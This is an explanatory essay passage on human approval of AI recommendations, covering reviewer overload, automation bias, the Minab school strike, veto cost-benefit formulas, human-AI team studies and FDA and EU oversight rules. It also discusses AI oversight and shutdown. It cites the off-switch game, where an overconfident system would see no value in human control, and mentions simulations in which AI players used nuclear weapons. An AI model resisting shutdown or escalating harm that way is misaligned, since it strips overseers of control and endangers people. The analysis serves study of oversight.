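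These clinicians were dismissing prompts, while a tired reviewer is more likely to approve an AI agent's plans. Both habits probably come from picking whichever response clears the screen fastest. Attackers already exploit habitual approval. In 2022, an intruder with an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. According to Uber, the contractor eventually accepted one. No AI recommendation was involved, but a security analyst approving one containment action after another is in a similar position.

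### Two reviewers with the same file

Organisations often respond to this risk by adding a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently misses half the flaws, a quarter will get past both. In the earlier example, flawed approvals would fall from 15 to 7.5.

But reviewers usually miss many of the same flaws. Suppose 12 of the 30 flawed recommendations come from data errors that reviewers cannot detect from the screen. A reviewer who catches half of all flaws must then catch 15 of the other 18. A second, equally good reviewer will on average catch 2.5 of the remaining 3, so 12.5 flawed recommendations still pass. A third reduces this to about 12.1, and adding more reviewers cannot reduce it below 12.

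More generally, if *v* is the share of flaws that the file reveals, *c* is the chance that a reviewer catches one of those, and *k* is the number of reviewers:

flawed approvals = N × e × [(1 − v) + v(1 − c)ᵏ]

Adding reviewers reduces only the second term. To reduce the first, someone has to get information that isn't in the file, for example from a new photograph or a call to the power station.

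The formula still overstates the benefit of a second reviewer, because it treats the two people's misses as unrelated whenever a flaw is visible. If both read the same well-written summary, they may overlook the same sentence, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a plan may look less carefully. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them.

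### The pace of targeting in Iran

The US campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, shows how large these numbers can get. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) puts the total for the first four days at nearly 2,000. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

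The Maven Smart System helped officers choose targets and weapons. Klare adds that after a strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Reviewers can therefore have a new list to check soon after each round of strikes.

The 1,000 targets struck on the first day weren't necessarily recommendations that someone reviewed that day, so that figure can't reliably be used in the load formula. The United States had compiled lists of fixed sites in Iran long before the war, so reviewers could have checked many of them in advance. The number of reviewers, the time they had and the share of targets they rejected are not public.

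Even the AI's contribution to the total is uncertain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is also the number of targets struck, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Georgia Tech's and Defense One's accounts describe a more modest role for Claude, helping planners sort information and set priorities.

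In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, said that reviewers had "exceedingly small" windows for checking intelligence and that mistakes would follow. He gave no measured times. He also argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with success in the war. Reviewing targets one at a time can't correct that mistake, because officers could approve 13,000 lawful targets without anyone asking whether striking them would achieve the campaign's aims.

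Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether anyone checks the results afterwards. The flawed-approval formula helps to explain why, because a military that doesn't investigate what its strikes hit can't estimate the share of recommendations that were flawed or the share of flaws that its reviewers caught.

### The school in Minab

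On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed close by.

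Reported death tolls differ. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, and Just Security reports at least 165 people killed. Iranian authorities put the toll at 175 or more, according to Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026). Iranian state media later reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had been killed.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. It also had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation, found that the building's civilian use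 was easy to discover online.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with information on foreign forces, still classified the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, reportedly used this classification to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues first reported in March, in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

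The US had several chances to correct the record. An analyst noticed changes at the site years before the war. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the targeting staff missed the analyst's note because the military's systems weren't connected. A separate surveillance tool also detected the changes, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), but its findings never reached the target database.

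The target-development software included alerts instructing users to re-verify old intelligence. Three anonymous sources told CNN that officials repeatedly ignored these warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. This is the reported failure most consistent with reviewers having too much to check, but it is also among the least certain, because it depends on anonymous accounts that the Pentagon has not confirmed.

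Human review came on top of these warnings. Albergotti (2026) describes the usual process in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Central Command keeps a list of targets compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Human reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for a computer-vision check that compares old and new satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested that check for Minab.

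Each layer of review could approve the target without noticing the error. A lawyer who started from the agency's classification would have seen a naval base, which is a lawful target, and Just Security concludes that such a review would not have exposed the mistake. The reviewers just before the strike had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared current images with older ones. They could only request that comparison after noticing an anomaly, which was hard to see without it. This resembles the second reviewer's problem, with several people approving a target based on one outdated record.

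A recent image and someone who knew what had changed might have helped, but more time with the same file probably would not have. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, so the military had enough time overall to notice the change. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that the lesson was to review target lists periodically and more closely. That is also a large review task, and it grows every time someone adds a site to the list.

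### What part did AI play?

It is unclear whether AI played any part in the choice of the school. Officials told The New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and called it human error. Albergotti's sources agree, saying that the base was a fixed target chosen in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command had declined to comment on AI's role because the investigation was pending.

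Other accounts are more open to the possibility that AI contributed. Just Security reports that investigators were examining whether AI-assisted mapping tools had repeated the old classification or failed to flag it. Klare, summarising a preliminary Central Command assessment, writes that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but he considers AI's role unclear and human error the most likely cause.

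Some lawyers object to treating human error and software as separate explanations. Völkerrechtsblog points out that software built to organise large volumes of intelligence can quickly carry an outdated label through the process, and that officers may trust the result because it looks like fresh analysis. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify an existing failure even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. This could have happened in Minab, but no published finding shows that it did.

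Militaries have made such mistakes without modern AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab alongside two US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified civilians in 2021.

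Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI might have prevented the strike, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. An internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, especially since one surveillance tool had already detected the changes. But that tool's warning had no effect, so a better detector would have helped only if its findings had reached the target database and someone had acted on them.

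The strike is therefore good evidence that people can approve an action based on an error made much earlier, but it is not evidence that AI selected the school.

The official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon had still not published them by November 26, according to O'Connor. It gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. On May 19, the head of Central Command said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers say the general had already submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In July, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

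### The hearing in Congress

On September 16, 2026, members of Congress heard evidence on whether human approval is enough to keep AI-assisted targeting under human control. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems among the technologies under discussion and mentions concern about losing meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough as AI takes on a larger military role.

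The load formula supports their concern in principle, since a rule that a person must approve every strike doesn't limit how many strikes that person has to approve in an hour. The hearing was poorly placed to establish whether US reviewers in Iran were actually overloaded. In March, Human Rights Watch had asked Congress for a hearing on how US forces distinguish civilians from combatants and what role automated systems play in choosing targets, but the September hearing covered military AI and human rights in general. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, the organisations most likely to know how long each review took.

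## Why should a human keep final authority?

One reason to keep a person in charge is to check the system's recommendations, though human approval often works poorly as a check. A person can also answer for the result, make value judgements and supply facts the software lacks, and the people affected may have a claim to a human decision. These reasons don't justify a human veto over every recommendation, because a veto does harm when someone rejects good advice or takes too long to accept it. The case is stronger for human authority over a system's goals, its limits and whether it runs.

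### Someone to answer for the result

If a switching plan blacks out a city, residents will want someone to explain the decision and perhaps be punished for it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Its programmers couldn't have predicted the choice, its commander didn't control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Requiring a person to approve each strike appears to solve this problem.

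Accountability may also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students on a simulated flight showed less automation bias when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

But a person can take the blame without having had much control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, human operators can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

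In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver was at fault, but the people who designed and tested the car had far more control over how it worked.

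Responsibility is a good reason to give a person final authority only if they have the time, information and power to exercise it. Otherwise, investigators can name the person who signed off and may overlook whoever chose the software or set staffing levels.

### Values and facts outside the data

The earlier choice between a safer grid and an uninterrupted factory depends on a value judgement, but that doesn't mean the operator on shift should make it. Neither the factory's owners nor the households on the network chose her to weigh their interests, and a colleague might make the opposite choice the next day.

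In the United States, a points system has ranked the candidates for each donated lung since March 2023. At its launch, 25% of the weight went to medical urgency and 25% to expected survival after the transplant. The rest went to factors such as how hard it is to find a match, whether the candidate is a child, and how hard it is to transport the organ. People chose these weights in advance, after public consultation, so humans still make the value judgement, but not separately for each organ. A surgeon can refuse a lung on her patient's behalf but can't give it to whichever patient she thinks most deserving.

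Local knowledge is a better reason for a human to keep authority over individual decisions. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, a grid operator could learn by phone that a repair crew is still working at a substation.

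People overrule recommendations too often because they see exceptions that aren't there. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and experts did relatively worse when they had also interviewed the person. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that gave applicants a job test and let managers overrule its recommendations. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had been acting on useful private knowledge, their hires should have stayed longer.

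Those studies concern routine predictions with many past cases to learn from, and private knowledge probably matters more in an unusual emergency. Even then, a veto isn't always the best way to use that knowledge. The operator can often enter the missing fact and ask for a new ranking, which keeps whatever the software got right.

### A check on hidden faults

Human authority can also limit the harm from a fault or a wrong objective that nobody has detected. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used software that estimated the risk to each child. A glitch made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. Staff had information besides the score, from the call itself and the family's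 records. The study is unusually good evidence because the fault was real and the staff were doing their normal jobs.

One correct refusal can sometimes justify many unnecessary ones. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and that ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the warning. His superiors might have hesitated to retaliate anyway, so it is hard to know how much his judgement changed the outcome. Petrov also had independent evidence, which the reviewers of the Minab target apparently lacked.

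### A claim to a human decision

Some people would object to a machine's decisions even if they were always right. A patient who doesn't get the last intensive care bed may feel entitled to a decision by a person who considers her situation, listens to her and can change their mind. On this view, handing the choice to software treats her as a case to process, whatever the outcome.

Bigman and Gray found in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) that participants disliked the idea of machines making medical, military and legal decisions, even when the results were good. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced their aversion. People's preference for a human decision-maker doesn't necessarily mean they are owed one.

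The argument is also weaker where the decision-maker barely considers the case. A patient gains little from a doctor who approves her treatment in ten seconds, and many patients would presumably prefer the more accurate decision if they had to choose. A person targeted by a missile can't plead with an officer any more than with software. Defenders can reply that someone should at least recognise that a life is at stake before ending it, but that would require the officer to think about the strike rather than just sign off on it.

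### When a veto pays

Leaving responsibility and entitlement aside, a veto improves results if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it blocks. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong. The person rejects a wrong recommendation with probability *h* and a right one with probability *f*. G is the average gain from rejecting a wrong recommendation, and L is the average loss from rejecting a right one. A veto then helps if:

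p·h·G > (1 − p)·f·L

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she rejects 20 of the 50 wrong ones and about 48 of the 950 right ones. Her veto does more good than harm only if the gain from rejecting a wrong recommendation is more than about 2.4 times the loss from rejecting a right one.

That condition is easy to meet when following a wrong recommendation would kill someone and rejecting a right one would only cause an hour's delay. It is much harder to meet when both mistakes can be fatal, as in treating sepsis.

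The required ratio of G to L is (1 − p)/p × f/h, so it rises as the system improves. The table compares an attentive reviewer, who catches 40% of wrong recommendations, with a tired one, who catches 10%. Both reject 5% of correct recommendations.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Required G/L, attentive reviewer | Required G/L, tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 9.5 |
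| 1% | 12 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 500 |

A reviewer who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones rejects both equally often, so *h* equals *f*. Her veto then helps only if p·G is greater than (1 − p)·L. But in that case the recommendations do more harm than good on average, and rejecting all of them would be better.

The condition is only a guide because it uses averages. A reviewer's catch rate understates her value if she misses small errors but catches catastrophic ones. G also depends on what she does after rejecting a plan, since the plan she substitutes may be no better. *f* is hard to measure because nobody sees what would have happened if she had approved the plans she rejected.

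### When the system is the better judge

Medicine now provides some strong evidence that software can outperform the person checking it. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system the company presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO has to gather the facts of a case itself, whereas most earlier tests gave an AI model all of them at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a coordinating program runs a simulated panel of medical experts. The system chooses what to ask about the patient's history, decides which tests to order and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive.

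The very hard cases came from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and a separate set represented more typical emergency patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

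A version designed to save money still diagnosed 81% of the hard cases correctly.

Gaps this large make it hard to argue that doctors should overrule such a system whenever they disagree with it. The system was wrong on 17% of the hard cases. If correcting a wrong diagnosis does as much good as overturning a right one does harm, then G equals L and the condition reduces to h/f > 0.83/0.17, so a doctor would have to be about five times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. She would also have to find the right diagnosis herself, which physicians with references managed in only about a third of these cases.

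But the study compared the system with individual generalists, and a hospital would normally send such unusual patients to specialists. The cases were simulations, so the scores don't show whether patients would recover faster or live longer. The study also didn't test a doctor working with the system, which is the arrangement in question here. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians'.

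Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a result similar to Microsoft's. In a study of emergency cases, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians.

### People and AI together

A person who is less accurate than the software could still improve the result by catching some of its mistakes. To find out how often that happens, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the experiments are directly relevant to final authority.

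The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*. This is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. (A small correction adjusts for experiments with few participants.)

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
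| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in experiments where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| The same, in experiments where the person was better | +0.46 |

People did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better alone, adding people made the results worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. For every 100 reviews, people changed four more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In identifying birds, the AI alone also scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100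 pictures. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, a human veto is less likely to help when the system outperforms its user.

According to an article in Medical Economics, once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to check its work tends to make outcomes worse.

Results vary widely around these averages. "The better partner" is also a demanding standard, because researchers can identify that partner after the experiment, while a hospital buying a new system may not know which partner is better for its own patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate current language models and mostly used systems that sort cases into categories. Results may also have improved over time, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022–23 experiments showed no overall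 effect in either direction.

That improvement hasn't lasted in newer research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, though a second AI agent from a different model family largely agreed with the first.

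Other researchers think the experiments underestimate what people can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Those conditions make it hard to learn when to trust an adviser.

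Ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and their results tended to be better. The difference was clearest in studies where the AI explained its answers. With feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.30 above the better of the two alone, though the range of plausible values included zero. Without feedback, they scored 0.31 below. But no study randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Feedback is also scarce in many operational settings, such as wars where nobody investigates what the strikes hit.

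Some recent results are more favourable to people. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, by then an old model, outperformed GPT-4o alone. The researchers attribute this kind of benefit to drawing out useful answers, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree. A person who sees only a finished plan and an approval button can't do much to draw out useful answers.

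When the human contributes also seems to matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies. Teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both partners working alone less often than expected, but they did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed its work to the other. A veto at the end of the process is also a handover.

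The best results may come from giving no one a veto. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. Doctors clearly contributed something the software lacked, but their diagnoses counted as votes in a collective decision. A system that always followed the collective would sometimes overrule the doctor in charge.

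### When review takes too long

Even a good veto has a cost if everyone has to wait for it. If the average delay costs *c* per recommendation, the condition becomes:

p·h·G − (1 − p)·f·L > c

In the earlier example, suppose G is 10 times L. The veto is then worth about 0.15L per recommendation, and if the delay causes a larger loss than that, the review does more harm than good. The delay affects every recommendation, including the roughly 930 out of 1,000 that the reviewer approves.

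Advocates of AI-enabled military staffs believe that delay is becoming more harmful. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, argue that America's staff system, which dates back some 200 years to Napoleon, is too slow for a war in which AI agents act in milliseconds. They say AI can cut the time some decisions take from days to minutes. They also expect China to attack American decision networks, which would make large central headquarters vulnerable. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), based on research at Jensen and Strohmeyer's think tank, adds that headquarters have grown larger to handle more information and now suffer from "too many cooks in the kitchen".

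Jensen and Strohmeyer's argument supports smaller staffs and faster planning more than it supports removing the final review. If software cuts planning from three days to ten minutes, the whole process is still more than 99% shorter after adding a fifteen-minute review. Jensen and Strohmeyer also want people to verify recommendations and take over if networks fail. The Pentagon's AI office supported their report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the military, so both the office and Strohmeyer have an interest in wider adoption.

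The case against human review is much stronger when a decision is due within seconds. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance device called TCAS, which tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their devices exchange signals so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at the same altitude, on course to collide above Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller responsible for them, in Zurich, was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled a visual warning system and the main telephone lines. He saw the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

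The Russian crew followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on board. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other.

German investigators found in 2004 that the rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual, for example, gave great weight to air traffic control. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing the aircraft until the conflict is over.

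A human override is dangerous here because each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows its own. One person's sensible-looking correction can therefore cause a collision even when both instructions were good. The controller also had older information than the devices and didn't know what they had told the crews. In the veto condition, L is enormous and there is too little time for anyone to achieve a high *h*.

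However, TCAS is a poor model for most agentic systems. It handles one narrow task with a clear measure of success, and engineers have tested it on huge numbers of simulated encounters. A planner that recommends airstrikes or treatments works with disputed goals and incomplete data, and usually has more than a few seconds. In most aircraft, pilots still fly the TCAS manoeuvre themselves and can refuse it if, for instance, it would stall the aircraft. People also exercised authority over the device by deciding in advance when it should take priority.

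### Authority over goals, limits and shutdown

People can give up final authority over individual decisions and still keep authority over what the system is trying to do, what it may never recommend and when it must stop. For example, a hospital could let software adjust a drug dose every minute without approval, while its doctors choose the target blood pressure, set a maximum dose and keep a switch that stops the pump.

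Annett and Giordano argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that a veto over a specific strike comes "far too late" to keep people in control. This fits the border-crisis simulations described earlier, in which the AI players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave one side an explicit objective. A person who approved each move could have refused the nuclear strike, but changing the objective might have prevented the AI from proposing it.

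Authority over goals also makes better use of limited human attention. Reviewing 10,000 recommendations for eight minutes each takes more than 1,300 hours. A committee could instead spend 100 hours debating how much weight each goal should get across all 10,000, test those weights on past cases and publish its reasons. But one bad choice would then affect every recommendation, and no committee can foresee details such as a repair crew still at work in a substation, so general rules can't fully replace authority over individual decisions.

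Automatic limits and a quick way to shut a system down matter most when events move too fast for a person to review each action. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Nobody could have approved those orders one by one, but an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped most of them, as would a fast shutdown. Instead, staff tried to fix the problem while the system was running, and one of their changes made it worse.

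*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why a machine should leave its off switch to a person. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off or let a person decide. Suppose the plan has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 50. Acting is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always stops the plan when it would cause the loss and never when it would produce the benefit, letting her decide is worth 9 on average.

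The robot in this model benefits from human control because it is uncertain whether its plan serves the person's interests. The benefit shrinks if the person makes mistakes and disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good. A system that is too confident in the wrong objective would therefore calculate no benefit from human control of the off switch, which is a reason for people to keep that control whatever the system calculates.

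Shutting down the system is a real option only if the work can continue safely without it. A hospital can usually go back to adjusting a drip by hand, whereas a grid operator who hasn't planned a switching sequence for years may have no good alternative to the software. Petrov could refuse to act, but an operator facing an overloaded line may cause a blackout by doing nothing.

The people with authority over goals, limits and staffing should also share responsibility for the results. A man who lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen mid-air collision killed the controller who had been on duty in 2004. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide, including three managers who had tolerated leaving one controller alone at night.

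## What do laws and official rules require of the human decision?

A court can punish people after an accident, as the Swiss court did after Überlingen, but most rules on decision support apply earlier, when a company designs or sells the software. Many of these rules cover systems that only recommend. They usually require the software to allow a human check but don't require anyone to perform one. Under European data-protection law, which goes further, a person's approval may not count if it is only a formality. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to verify their targets, but the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy largely omits software that suggests targets.

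### Software that isn't a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and can require evidence that a product is safe and effective before anyone sells it. In 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of this system. To qualify, software has to pass all four tests set out in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance:

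1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and sensors, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, a radiologist's written report or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct her judgement. (Software that advises patients is a device.)
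4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth test concerns final authority. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted data. In one of the agency's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure. It names the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and indicates whether anything was missing from the patient's record. A doctor can then read the guidelines, which are a source independent of the software.

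However, the test depends on what the manufacturer intends and provides, not on what doctors do. A doctor who approves every recommendation in ten seconds doesn't turn the program into a device. In its examples, the FDA assumes that doctors will have enough time and training. The agency says some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but it sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations doctors should catch. The guidance isn't binding, so developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

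The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026, and again on January 29. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the 2022 version, which was stricter in several ways.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or unranked | Can pass the third test | Can pass the third test |
| Single recommendation | Fails the third test | Still fails, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests |
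| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth tests | Fail the fourth test |
| Explanation of the method | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

In 2022, the FDA preferred a list to a single answer because of automation bias. It argued that a user who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. Critics replied that the rule made developers "engineer artificial choice" even when guidelines clearly pointed to one treatment, according to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

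The evidence for the FDA's original worry is mixed. In the sepsis experiment, for example, physicians given a single recommendation did at least as well as those given several options. A list of options is also a weak safeguard if the developer pads it with poor alternatives.

The new policy creates a different problem, because someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and the developer will often do this before any doctor sees the patient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined how developers should make this judgement. The agency also hasn't changed its reading of the statute. It has only announced that it won't enforce the rules in these cases, a policy it could reverse more easily than Congress could change the law.

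### When there is no time to review

Under the fourth test, the FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, because a professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

Small differences between products can therefore determine whether the device rules apply. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside the device rules, but not if it predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of software that detects sepsis or a stroke from a patient's records and alerts a doctor. It is a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision, even though the doctor decides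 what to do next.

It is sensible to regulate the software more when the human check is likely to be weaker. But a heavy workload can also leave a reviewer short of time, even when no decision is urgent. A pharmacist who has to approve 60 routine recommendations in an hour has one minute for each, although none of the patients is in danger. The FDA's test covers how urgent the supported decision is, and a developer may not know how many decisions a hospital will give each member of staff.

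### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that only recommend, and it mentions automation bias by name. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the provision, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
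- "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
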